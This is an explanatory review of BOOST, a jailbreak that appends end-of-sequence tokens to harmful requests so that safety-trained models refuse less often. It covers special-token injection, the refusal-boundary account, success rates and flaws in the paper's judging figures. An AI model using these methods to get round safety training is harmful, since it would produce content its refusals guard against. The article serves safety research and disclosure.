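# BOOST: how appended end-of-sequence tokens weaken language models' refusals

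## End-of-sequence tokens, refusals and what BOOST found

An end-of-sequence token marks the end of a text for a language model. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced BOOST, a method that adds several of these tokens after a harmful request. The paper found that this makes some models less likely to refuse the request, even though the tokens contain no words.

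BOOST's finding concerns aligned models. These models first learn to predict text, and their developers then train them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on the content of the added text, such as a role for the model to play or examples in which a model complies. BOOST adds only end-of-sequence tokens, which mark where a text ends. Why these might affect a refusal depends on how a model receives text.

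### Tokens and the marker that ends a text

A language model does not process letters or words directly. Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, units that are often a word or part of one, and replaces each with a number. Under a scheme such as byte pair encoding, which *Context Collapse* (2026) takes as its example, common fragments like "un", "der" and "stand" may each be a token, so that the model can handle rare or compound words. The model then assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. For a text of three tokens the calculation is

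p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

where the upright bar means "given". To write a reply, the model draws one token at a time from these conditional probabilities, each time given everything that came before. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the markers of structure all sit in that one sequence. A marker added after a request can therefore alter the probability of every token in the reply, including the opening words of a refusal.

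Special tokens have assigned meanings, such as the start of a document or a change of speaker, and "are not used simply to represent text" (*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, 2025). The end-of-sequence token (eos) marks the end of a text or a reply. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows its simplest use, in a program that learns English-to-French translation. The code adds eos to the end of every training sentence, and a translation is complete when the model produces eos itself.

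In larger models, the token also came to mark boundaries between documents. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on windows of exactly 2,048 tokens and, for efficiency, packed several short documents into one window with an end-of-text token between them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that the token gives the model the information it needs to infer that the texts on either side are unrelated.

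The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini came across this second function by accident. In *Little Bobby endoftext* (2023), he describes asking GPT-4 for code that involved a tokenizer. The model produced the end-of-text token in the middle of its reply and then went on to write about obesity. Carlini guessed that the chat software stopped only at a different token, which marks the end of a conversation, while the underlying model still treated the end-of-text token as the end of a document and started a new one.

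More recent training pipelines handle the eos token in different ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that puts a single eos at each document's true end and prevents the model from using tokens from other documents in the same window. In the pipeline described in *Screening Is Enough* (2026), the model learns to predict eos after a document's last token, but eos never appears in the input, so the model never has to continue from it. According to that paper, including eos in the input would leave two poor options: training the model to predict the opening of an unrelated document from it, or excluding that position from the training signal. None of these pipelines, including GPT-3's, ends a document with several eos tokens in a row, so models trained in these ways have had little chance to learn what such a run means.

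### Chat templates and refusal training

Training on documents produces a base model, which only continues text. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller body of data, in this case conversations laid out as messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who work with open models, stresses that the conversation is still a single sequence of tokens. A chat template is the fixed arrangement of special tokens that separates user messages from model replies within that sequence.

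Templates differ even between models with the same base, such as the two fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B that the guide compares. Mistral's own template marks the start and end of each user message and puts eos after each of the model's replies. Zephyr's template labels each speaker and puts eos after every message, including the user's.

Hugging Face warns that the two models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers, and that a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it if the tokens that open a reply are missing. It also advises against adding special tokens, because a template should already contain all the ones the model needs and extras often hurt performance. Yu and colleagues report that a handful of extra eos tokens has a more selective effect than this advice would suggest. The models refuse less often but still follow what the request was about,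 rather than becoming somewhat worse at everything.

Models learn to refuse at the same stage of training as they learn the chat format. According to Yu and colleagues, developers start with a model that does not yet refuse and assemble a dataset that pairs harmful prompts with set replies such as "I cannot assist with that request." They then train the model by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce those replies, or by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it is rewarded for replies that people prefer. The resulting model tends to answer harmful prompts with one of the refusals. It learns which requests to refuse from examples rather than from a written rule. Jiang, Xu and colleagues note in *ChatBug* that developers typically fine-tune on data in a predefined chat template, and that researchers understand the template's effect on safety less well than its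 effect on performance.

Models trained this way refuse in much the same words. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that replies to unsafe requests consistently begin with one of a fixed set of phrases, such as "I'm sorry", in recent reasoning models as well as early chat models. The study uses 23 of these phrases. Much of the difference between refusing and answering therefore lies in the first few tokens of the reply, which come shortly after the tokens that BOOST adds.

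### Who can put the token into a message

A run of eos tokens inside a user's message is unusual under any of these templates. Mistral's template puts no eos token in the user's message, and Zephyr's adds exactly one. Refusal training on ordinary requests would not cover such a run unless developers had deliberately included examples of it.

An open-weight model is one whose developers have published its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for others to download. Anyone who runs such a model also runs its tokenizer, so they control the whole sequence that the model receives and can easily append end-of-sequence tokens to a prompt.

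Users of somebody else's service control only the text they type, so whether they can insert a special token depends on how the service treats text that looks like one. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) explains the problem, starting from a warning by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Every special token has a reserved number. A tokenizer can convert the typed form of the token into that number, or it can treat the characters as ordinary text and split them into several ordinary tokens. In Willison's example, which uses Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini, the same typed text becomes either one token with the special meaning or six tokens without it. Tokenizers should treat everything users type as ordinary text, but many implementations don't. Karpathy compares the result to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a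 web form runs as a database command.

Some developers took precautions. OpenAI's tokenizer library by default raises an error on text that matches a special token because, according to a comment in the code, such tokens "can be used to trick a model". Carlini found in 2023 that GPT-4 ignored the end-of-text token in a user's input, so he had to get the model to produce the token itself to set off the odd behaviour. Such precautions are evidently not universal, because *Token Injection* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, described attacks that insert special tokens through the standard input of both self-hosted and managed services.

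### The definition and its two uses

Yu and colleagues define BOOST in one line:

x′ = [x, eos, …, eos]

Here x is the user's prompt, and the brackets join it to the n copies of eos that follow. The experimenter chooses n. The model receives x′ in place of x, and the wording of x is unchanged. BOOST is a loose acronym for "Enhanced JailBreak Of Large Language MOdel via Silent *eos* Tokens".

BOOST uses the tokens in two ways. In the first, x is a bare harmful request and the tokens are the entire attack. This tests more cleanly whether a refusal can fail when the wording of the request is unchanged. Results varied widely between models. In the 2024 tests, the share of requests that succeeded rose to around 70 per cent on two of the models and stayed below 1 per cent on another.

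The second use adds eos tokens to an existing jailbreak to test whether they make it work more often. A jailbreak that adds meaningful text can draw the model's reply towards that text and away from the request. The result may be an empty jailbreak, a reply that does not refuse but does not answer the harmful request either. Yu and colleagues argue that eos tokens cause little of this distraction, because the model gives them little weight when it processes the rest of the prompt.

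### The two versions of the paper

The preprint of May 2024 has six authors. Jiahao Yu and Haozheng Luo contributed equally, and the others are Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu, Wenbo Guo, Han Liu and Xinyu Xing. Guo works at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the rest at Northwestern University. They combined BOOST with four jailbreak methods:

- GCG searches by computer for a string of tokens to add to the request, and needs full access to the model's parameters.
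- GPTFuzzer also searches for a prompt that works, but only by sending queries to the model.
- The In-Context Attack supplies examples in which a model complies with harmful requests.
- Competing Objectives adds the opening of a compliant answer, which sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse.

The first two can take hundreds of attempts per request, while the last two involve no search. BOOST tested 12 models from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Gemma, Tulu 2, Mistral, MPT, Qwen1.5 and Vicuna families. All are open-weight models from 2023 or early 2024, and the largest have 13 billion parameters, which is small for a chat model.

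A rewritten version, *Mind the Inconspicuous* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), appeared in August 2025 at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference on computer security, with Yan Chen of Northwestern as a seventh author. It expanded the tests to eight jailbreak methods and 16 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 2024 version had listed as a limitation that companies can filter eos tokens out of a user's input. The 2025 version used a new probing method to test commercial services and reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen did not filter them.

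The preprint explains the effect through an "ethical boundary", which the 2025 version calls the refusal boundary. This is a supposed dividing line in the model's hidden representations (the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer) between inputs it refuses and inputs it answers. The 2025 version also introduces the term "context segmentation" for the effect of the added tokens, which move both harmful and harmless inputs closer to that boundary. The term recalls the token's earlier use in separating unrelated documents, but a shift towards the boundary is not in itself evidence that the model treats the request as a finished document.

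The authors acknowledge in the preprint that malicious users could use BOOST to strengthen their attacks. They say they published it because the method is simple enough for attackers to discover independently, and because disclosure would alert developers to the risk and encourage work on defences. They also hoped to help others understand why models still answer some harmful prompts after safety training. They say they notified model providers before submitting the paper and recommended ways to reduce the risk. They released their code and data so that others could reproduce the experiments.

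The argument from simplicity is fair. Carlini had written publicly about the end-of-text token the year before, and a method that fits on one line would probably not have stayed unknown for long. Because the method is so short, the released code is little help to an attacker with BOOST itself and is mainly useful to people who want to check the measurements.

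## The refusal boundary and how added tokens may move a request towards it

Yu and colleagues explain BOOST in three steps. First, safety training gives a model an internal boundary between the requests it refuses and those it answers. Second, adding end-of-sequence tokens after a harmful request moves the input's hidden representation towards that boundary. Third, the tokens carry so little content that the model still answers the original request. The evidence for these steps is uneven, and if the tokens really carry so little content, it is harder to see how they move the representation.

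### A dividing line inside the model

The 2024 paper starts from a formula for the probability of a reply r to a prompt x:

P(r | x) = P(r | x, z₊) P(z₊ | x) + P(r | x, z₋) P(z₋ | x)

Here z is a "hidden concept", a property of the whole prompt that the model infers from its tokens. It has two values, z₊ for an ethical prompt and z₋ for an unethical one. The formula weights the replies the model would give in each case by the probability of that case.

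This equation is the law of total probability, so it holds whatever z records. The claim about language models comes from a further assumption that the model always refuses under z₋ and never refuses under z₊. The probability of a refusal is then P(z₋ | x). As an invented example, the model would refuse a request with P(z₋ | x) = 0.95 in 95 of 100 attempts, and a jailbreak that lowered the probability to 0.4 would reduce that to 40. Yu and colleagues therefore treat refusal as the output of an internal classifier, and a jailbreak as any change to x that moves it across the classifier's boundary.

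BOOST looks for such a boundary using 256 pairs of requests. The harmful request in each pair comes from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. ChatGPT changed as few words as possible to make a harmless version, such as turning "commit credit card fraud" into "prevent credit card fraud", and the researchers checked the results by hand. They ran the pairs through aligned and unaligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B and took each request's hidden representation, a long list of numbers, from the tenth-to-last layer. They plotted these representations using t-SNE, which places points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups in the aligned models and overlapped in the unaligned ones. Plots of other layers in the aligned models showed little separation in the early layers and clear separation in the deeper ones.

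Closely matched pairs matter because representations can separate for reasons unrelated to harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared malicious prompts with cleaned versions that kept the structure but neutralised the meaning. The two sets clustered together in all three models it examined, which suggests that the clusters mostly reflected prompt structure. Yu and colleagues kept the structure nearly constant, so structure is a less likely explanation for their result.

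The BOOST paper's claim that unaligned models do not separate harmful from harmless requests is less well supported. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) trained simple classifiers on hidden representations and found that they could tell malicious from normal inputs with over 95 per cent accuracy after the first few layers, about as well in unaligned models as in aligned ones. In *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead found much lower accuracy in the unaligned model Alpaca than in Vicuna and Llama-2. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models and prompts. Overlapping points in a t-SNE plot also do not prove that a model makes no distinction, because the plot can hide a difference that a classifier would find. Models may well learn to recognise harmful requests from ordinary text, and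 safety training may mainly teach them to refuse those requests. The disagreement does not undermine the explanation of BOOST, which requires only that aligned models separate the requests.

### How the tokens might move a request

The separate groups show that the position of a request's representation is correlated with refusal, but not that changing the position changes the reply. As evidence that it does, Yu and colleagues applied several kinds of jailbreak to a single request for a fake news story on Llama-2-7B-chat. They then measured the straight-line distance from each version's representation to the centre of the harmless requests.

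The version with a suffix from GCG, the computer search described earlier, came closest to the centre of the harmless group, at a distance of 17.77. The version with five eos tokens was next, at 26.45. The other six distances were similar, from 29.34 to 34.32, but the outcomes differed. The model still refused the prompts with one or two harmless example instructions, but not those with three examples, a GPTFuzzer template or an injected instruction. Distance to the centre is only a rough guide to which side of a boundary a point lies on, and one request cannot show how typical the ranking is.

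BOOST also plots the shift for many requests at once, using principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the directions in which it varies most. Adding eos tokens drew harmful and harmless requests closer together in Llama-2-7B and, more weakly, in Gemma-7B-IT. Some passages of the paper describe harmful requests moving towards the harmless region. Others describe both kinds of request moving towards the boundary, because the representation of eos itself lies "around" it.

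A one-dimensional illustration shows when these descriptions agree. It is a simplification made up for this purpose, not a measurement. Put the boundary at 0, refused requests below it and answered ones above. Suppose that the input's position is a weighted average of the request's position and the token's, with weight w on the token:

position = (1 − w) × request + w × token

| Weight on the token | Harmful request at −4, token at 0 | Harmful request at −4, token at +0.5 | Harmless request at +4, token at +0.5 |
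|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | +4 |
| 1/2 | −2 | −1.75 | +2.25 |
| 8/9 | −0.44 | 0 | +0.89 |
| 0.95 | −0.2 | +0.28 | +0.68 |

If the eos token lies exactly on the boundary, the harmful request keeps getting closer but never crosses. Both requests also approach the boundary if the token lies slightly on the harmless side, but then the harmful one crosses once w passes 8/9, and the harmless one never does. So both of the paper's descriptions can be true if eos is slightly on the harmless side. Yu and colleagues do not measure which side it is on.

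The illustration also shows that the tokens may need much more weight than the request to move it across the boundary. At a weight of 8/9, they count for eight times as much. A request that starts at −0.5 crosses at a weight of 1/2, so borderline requests should cross first. However, a simple average cannot explain everything. More weight on the token moves an average steadily in one direction, but Yu and colleagues saw requests that succeeded with five tokens and failed with six.

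The 2024 account of the experiment also does not specify which token's representation was measured, which makes the shift harder to interpret. Models of this kind compute each token's representation from that token and the ones before it, so tokens added after a request cannot change the representation of any word in the request. The shift can appear only at a later position. If the measurement was taken at the last token of the chat template, it compared the same token with and without the additions, which is a fair test. If it was taken at the last token of the user's message, it compared an ordinary word with an eos token. Harmful and harmless messages might then look alike only because they both end in the same token.

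### Attention and the "silent" tokens

The third step concerns attention, the mechanism by which each token's representation draws on earlier tokens. A model does this in many parallel units called heads. Each head computes

Attention(S) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where S is the input. Q and K are two sets of vectors whose match determines how strongly one token draws on another, and d is a scaling constant. The softmax function turns these matches into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. V holds the value vectors, the content that each token passes on. A token's contribution through a head is its weight multiplied by its value vector.

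Attention weights are never zero, so every added token takes some weight away from the request. Yu and colleagues argue that the text in other jailbreaks distracts a model this way. In their GCG example, the model answered with a nonsensical headline built from words in the suffix. They compared that suffix with eos tokens in one attention head in the tenth-from-last layer of Llama-2-7B-chat. The eos tokens had much lower "attention values" and attention outputs. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this is one head out of 1,024.

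The paper does not make clear whether its plots show attention weights or the value vectors in V. The text describes the plotted values as a sign of how relevant a token is, which fits attention weights. But the plots are labelled "value", and the section heading, "Attention Sink by *eos* Tokens", also fits V better. An attention sink is normally a token that receives a lot of attention weight while passing on little content. If eos tokens are sinks in this sense, their weights are high and their value vectors small, so the heading contradicts the plots if they show weights.

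If the eos tokens have low attention weights and small outputs, they would have hardly any effect through this head. The shift would then have to come through other heads or layers, or from reading the representation at an eos token itself. Attention sinks could have an effect without contributing content, because they would take weight away from the request. If the request's share of the weight in a head fell from 0.8 to 0.4, its contribution there would halve. The signal would fade towards neutral without changing sign, much as it does in the table's column with the token at 0. This would explain how a "silent" token can move a representation, but it is a conjecture. If it is correct, the model should also represent the subject of the request more weakly.

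The replies are better evidence that BOOST avoids empty jailbreaks, because Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if ChatGPT also judged the reply relevant to the request.

One head in one model is a narrow basis for a general account, because models trained in the same way can fail on different jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave identical safety training to models with a billion parameters and compared which jailbreak prompts each failed to refuse. The correlation was 0.984 between two copies from the same pretraining run, but 0.811 between two runs on the same data with different random seeds. Where eos lies relative to the refusal boundary could likewise vary between models with the same data and safety training.

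### Recognising harm and refusing it

The assumption that Yu and colleagues add to their formula implies that a model cannot answer a request it internally represents as harmful. Later work suggests that models do answer such requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the hidden representations. In Llama-2 the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of around 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

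The two signals also appeared at different places in the input. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests grouped with refused harmful requests. At the last token of the template, the accepted harmful requests grouped with accepted harmless ones. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the researchers explain that they examined these positions because models refused harmful instructions much less often when they removed the template tokens after the instruction.

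To test for a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues added each direction to the hidden representations of a harmless request and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader of the post objected that "No" also counts as a refusal word in this design, which makes the second result less telling but does not affect the first. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may simply promote refusal wording.

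BOOST's tokens fall between the two places that Zhao and colleagues examined, the last word of the request and the template tokens, where refusal seems to form. Because BOOST's tokens come after the last word of the request, they cannot alter any signal of harm there. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the tokens make a model "believe the input is much less harmful". If their models work as Zhao and colleagues describe, the signal of harm more likely remains but fails to produce a refusal. The 2025 term "refusal boundary" fits that reading better than "ethical boundary".

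Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, tested which tokens carry refusal. They paired requests that a model refused with jailbroken versions that it answered. They then overwrote small parts of the model's internal state on the jailbroken version with the matching parts from the refused one, choosing at each step the change that they estimated would bring the next-token probabilities closest to those for the refused request. In Llama-3.1-8B, about six changes on average were enough to restore the refusal. These changes were mostly to the user's words in early layers, but shifted towards template tokens and punctuation by the middle layers. Kumar and Ahuja judged refusal by the first token of the reply, which is an imperfect measure, but the pattern agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found.

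Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) report in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that the most effective jailbreaks strongly reduce a model's internal signal of harm, but that the reduction differs between types of attack. Kumar and Ahuja therefore explain each successful jailbreak separately. Their method would suit BOOST well. If restoring the original state of the template tokens alone brought the refusal back, it would show that the added tokens weaken refusal by changing that state, which the projections cannot show.

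### Appended spaces and context segmentation

The way a meaningless token defeats a refusal can also be explained without a boundary. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe discovering, through an error in another experiment, that adding a single space after the end of the chat template made Vicuna-7B answer harmful requests. On 100 requests from AdvBench, the share of replies without a refusal rose from 3 to 100 per cent for Vicuna-7B and from 21 to 58 per cent for Mistral-7B. It stayed at 0 for Llama-2-7B and reached only 3 per cent for Llama-3-8B. The researchers identified refusals by looking for refusal phrases, and this method matched their own judgement for 74 of the 80 replies they checked by hand.

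They trace the effect of the added space to training data. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word that follows, so a space on its own is rare. In 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a lone space was most often a number. No model began its reply with a number under the normal template, but many did after the added space. A reply that opens with "1" tends to continue as a list instead of a refusal. In Llama-2 and Llama-3, the space barely changed the most likely next tokens, which fits their resistance to it.

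This account does not apply directly to BOOST. The added space comes immediately before the reply, whereas template tokens separate BOOST's eos tokens from it. An unrelated document usually follows eos in pretraining data, so by the same reasoning the model should change the subject, as in Carlini's accident with GPT-4, but BOOST's successful replies still address the request. Part of the argument may still apply. Lin and colleagues suggest that models trained on one rigid input format are easily disrupted by small departures from it, and a run of eos tokens inside a user's message is such a departure. Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because rare ordinary tokens did not help when Yu and colleagues tried them on Gemma-2B.

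The term "context segmentation", from the 2025 version, suggests why eos in particular should matter: the tokens may split the input into parts, so that the model handles what follows them as partly separate from the request. The abstract, however, identifies the phenomenon only by the shift towards the boundary. If the tokens do separate the request from what follows, the template tokens after them should attend less to its words, which researchers could measure across all attention heads. The separation would also have to be partial, since a model that had lost the request could not answer it.

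Harmless requests would provide another test. If eos lies slightly on the harmless side of the boundary, adding it to harmless requests should leave the replies largely unchanged. If it lies on the refusing side in some models, those models should start refusing harmless requests near the boundary.

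## How much the added tokens raise attack success

In the 2024 tests, end-of-sequence tokens on their own made all 12 models answer more of the harmful requests. The gain ranged from 1 of the 128 requests on Llama-2-13B to 91 on Vicuna-7B-1.5, and half of the models gained 12 requests or fewer. Each request was tried with 19 different numbers of tokens, while the baseline had a single try, so these figures overstate the effect of any one number of tokens.

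### The requests and the two checks

Yu and colleagues drew 128 harmful requests from AdvBench, on subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. These differ from the requests in their plots of hidden representations. Each request counts for 0.78 percentage points in the results. The models ran with their default system prompts at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, so any change in the reply should come from the change in the prompt.

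The attack success rate is the share of requests for which an attack gets a reply that passes two checks. The first check searches the reply for 31 phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot", and counts the attack as a failure if it finds one. In the second, ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) reads the request and the reply. It is told to flag only replies that give harmful content on the topic, and to treat refusals, irrelevant answers and explanations of why something is dangerous as safe. The second check is meant to catch empty jailbreaks, which the phrase search would miss.

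The phrase search's list includes ordinary expressions such as "helpful" and "instead of", so a harmful reply containing one counts as a failed attack regardless of ChatGPT's verdict. This makes the reported success rates somewhat too low.

### A fixed number of tokens added to a search

The fairest comparisons involve GCG and GPTFuzzer, the two attacks that search for a working prompt. Yu and colleagues ran each search with and without a fixed number of eos tokens. Both versions had the same limit per request, 500 steps for GCG and 100 queries for GPTFuzzer.

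The tokens raised GCG's success rate by more than 30 points on both Llama-2 chat models, but by only 1.8 points on Vicuna-7B-1.3, where GCG already succeeded on most requests. GPTFuzzer gained more than 20 points on Llama-2-7B, about 30 on Gemma-7B and about 4.5 on Tulu-2-13B. On several other models it had little room to improve, because it reached nearly 100 per cent within its first 20 attempts without the tokens. When an attack's final success rate was similar with and without the tokens, it often took fewer steps with them. On Tulu-2-7B, more than 10 per cent of requests succeeded before GCG had changed its starting suffix.

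A gain of 30 points is large for an attack that is already strong. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GCG without extra tokens succeeded 58 per cent of the time on Llama-2-7B and 17.5 per cent on Llama-3-8B. Its set-up differs from BOOST's, so these figures allow only a rough comparison.

The GCG comparison is not perfectly even, despite the equal budgets. To save time, Yu and colleagues started judging replies only once the search had made enough progress by its internal measure, and then only every few steps. If eos tokens speed up the search, the runs with tokens reach that stage earlier and have more replies judged, which gives the judges more chances to make a mistake in the attack's favour. Yu and colleagues do not report how many replies were judged in each version. They also did not run GCG with the same number of some other token, which would show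 how much of the gain is specific to eos.

### The tokens alone

For the bare requests, Yu and colleagues did not fix the number of tokens. They tried every number from 1 to 19 on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. The results for all 12 models were:

| Model | No added tokens (%) | Any of 19 token counts (%) | Extra requests answered, of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B-1.5 | 0 | 71.09 | 91 |
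| Tulu-2-7B | 0.78 | 68.75 | 87 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 0 | 32.03 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.53 | 28.12 | 11 |
| MPT-7B | 5.47 | 15.63 | 13 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.56 | 12.50 | 14 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0 | 10.94 | 14 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 9.38 | 12 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.91 | 7.81 | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 5.47 | 7 |
| Vicuna-7B-1.3 | 3.12 | 5.47 | 3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 | 0.78 | 1 |

The median success rate with added tokens is about 11.7 per cent, so the rates of around 70 per cent are exceptional. Small counts also make the estimated rates imprecise. For example, Llama-2-7B's 12 successes in 128 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 16 per cent.

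Llama-2-7B-chat, Tulu-2-7B and Vicuna-7B-1.5 were all fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, yet their rates are 9, 69 and 71 per cent. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat and Tulu 2 also share a base model, and their rates differ by 31 points. Because the base models are the same, these gaps must come from fine-tuning, which includes both the refusal training and the chat template that each model learned. Meta trained its Llama-2 chat models heavily for safety, so the simplest explanation is that eos tokens defeat shallow refusal training much more easily than thorough training.

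Yu and colleagues also tried the 19 token counts with the two attacks that involve no search. The In-Context Attack, which shows the model examples of compliance, had a success rate below 2.5 per cent on most models without the tokens, and the rate usually rose by a few points with them. The success rate of Competing Objectives, which supplies the opening of a compliant answer, rose from 3.91 to 45.32 per cent on Tulu-2-7B and from 3.12 to 67.18 per cent on Vicuna-7B-1.5.

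Combining the tokens with other methods often lowered the success rate, however. On seven of the 12 models, the tokens alone succeeded more often than any combination with examples or a compliant opening. The largest drop was on Vicuna-7B-1.5, where adding the tokens to bare requests succeeded 71.09 per cent of the time, but only 3.91 per cent when the prompt also included one example of compliance. Yu and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt may need more eos tokens. Such a drop does not fit the idea that the tokens make a model steadily more likely to answer, in addition to the effect of other attacks.

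### Nineteen tries against one

The bare requests and the two attacks without search give 60 comparisons between the attack success rate with added tokens and the rate without them. The rate with tokens was higher in 57 and equal in 3. It would be surprising if adding tokens often lowered the rate, because each request got 19 tries with tokens and one without.

Some of those chances could produce false positives, harmless replies that the judges count as jailbreaks. Suppose that this happens to 1 per cent of replies and that the 19 tries are independent. The chance of at least one false positive per request is then

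1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.17

or 17 per cent, which is more than eight of the 12 models scored. Yu and colleagues' own check of their judges found a higher false-positive rate of 6.15 per cent, and at that rate the same calculation gives 70 per cent.

The real figure must be much lower, because the tries are not independent. All 19 prompts contain the same request and differ only in how often one token is repeated. A model that plainly refuses one will often give nearly the same refusal to the next, and a judge that classifies the first refusal correctly will classify the others correctly too. If all 19 replies were identical, the chance of a false positive would stay at 1 per cent.

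The simple calculation greatly overestimates false positives for Llama-2-13B. With a 17 per cent chance per request, about 22 of the model's 128 requests would have been wrongly counted as successes. Only one request was counted as a success at all, although the search covered 2,432 combinations of a request and a token count, so false positives cannot have inflated this model's result by more than 0.78 points. That limit does not apply to Vicuna or Tulu. Llama-2-13B probably gave almost nothing but standard refusals, which the judges rarely mistake for jailbreaks because the phrase search catches them. Models that refuse less consistently give more of the ambiguous replies on which judges make mistakes. Even for those models, a false positive usually means that the reply contained no refusal phrase, so the tokens may have stopped the model from refusing without making its reply harmful.

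Even with perfect judges, 19 tries would still give an advantage, because a model's refusals can also flip for reasons that have little to do with eos. In one example, an In-Context Attack on Qwen1.5-7B succeeded with 5 tokens, failed with 6 and 7, and succeeded again with 8. Yu and colleagues suggest that further tokens can push the representation back to the refusing side of the boundary. That would explain the failure at 6 but not the success at 8, unless the representation moves back and forth. It seems more likely that this request was close to the point where the model switches between refusing and answering, so almost any small change could alter the outcome. A search over 19 small changes would find many such cases.

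Attackers can exploit this kind of variation without any special token. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that trying many variations of a request until one works is effective but often needs many samples. A proper control for BOOST would also give the baseline 19 tries, for instance by appending 1 to 19 commas. The BOOST paper has no such control for the bare requests. It also does not give the success rate at each token count, which would show whether a few counts work on most requests or whether the counts that work differ from request to request.

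The best-of-19 result is still relevant for assessing risk, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can easily make 19 attempts and pick the reply they want. It measures what such a person could obtain, but it is only a loose measure of how strongly eos tokens affect refusal.

### An inconsistency in the check of the judges

To test their judging method, Yu and colleagues labelled 200 replies by hand, half from GPTFuzzer and half from GCG, and compared the labels with each check and with the combination of the two:

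| Check | Accuracy (%) | Harmful replies detected (%) | Safe replies wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 67 | 88.46 | 44.62 |
| ChatGPT | 85 | 78.46 | 11.54 |
| Both combined | 92 | 88.46 | 6.15 |

The last row cannot be right as described. The combined method counts a reply as a jailbreak only if both checks do, so it cannot detect more harmful replies than ChatGPT alone. If ChatGPT alone detects 78.46 per cent, the combination cannot detect 88.46 per cent. Counting a reply as a jailbreak if either check does would not produce this row either, because that rule would wrongly flag at least 44.62 per cent of the safe replies.

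The paper's accuracy figures also do not match its stated split of 130 harmful replies and 70 safe ones. With that split, the phrase search would be 77 per cent accurate, not 67. All three accuracy figures are correct if 70 replies were harmful and 130 safe. The three false-positive rates then also correspond to whole numbers of replies (58, 15 and 8 out of 130), which they do not with 70. Yu and colleagues probably swapped the two totals in the text, which would be harmless but would not explain the impossible detection rate.

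If the combined method detects fewer harmful replies than the table shows, the attack success rates are too low. The method's rate of wrongly flagging safe replies, 6.15 per cent, matters more for the 19 tries, and nothing in the table contradicts it. But that rate comes from GCG and GPTFuzzer replies. Nobody labelled a sample of replies to requests with eos tokens alone, where the attack success rates depend most on the judges.

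### Whether other tokens do the same

To test whether the effect depends on eos specifically, Yu and colleagues repeated the GPTFuzzer experiment on Gemma-2B with other tokens in its place. The eos token worked best. The start-of-text token and the token for unknown text helped somewhat. The padding token, which programs use to bring inputs to equal length, did not help. Common tokens, such as a comma or "the", and tokens that rarely appear in training data lowered the success rate.

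On Gemma-2B, then, the gain does not come simply from a longer prompt or from repeating one token. Extra tries cannot explain the differences either, because GPTFuzzer had the same number of queries with every token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports a consistent result from a separate experiment on a small Qwen model. It used 128 harmful instructions to measure a signal in the model's hidden representations that drives refusal. Appending random suffixes left the signal high, but appending a suffix built to break refusals lowered it to about the level of harmless instructions.

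The comparison does not show that eos is unique. It covers only one model and one attack, and two other special tokens also had some effect on that model. Lin and colleagues added a single space, which is not a special token, and it too worked far better on a Vicuna model than on the Llama chat models. Some models seem to be vulnerable to several kinds of unusual input, and eos may be one of the more effective.

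### Larger models and tests by other researchers

In the abstract of the 2025 version, Yu and colleagues report that eos tokens "significantly" increase the success rate across the wider set of models and jailbreak methods. The largest model is more than five times the size of the largest one tested in 2024, so the effect is not confined to small models. The abstract gives no individual rates, and the increases may vary as widely as in 2024, when the success rate rose 71 points on one model and less than one point on another.

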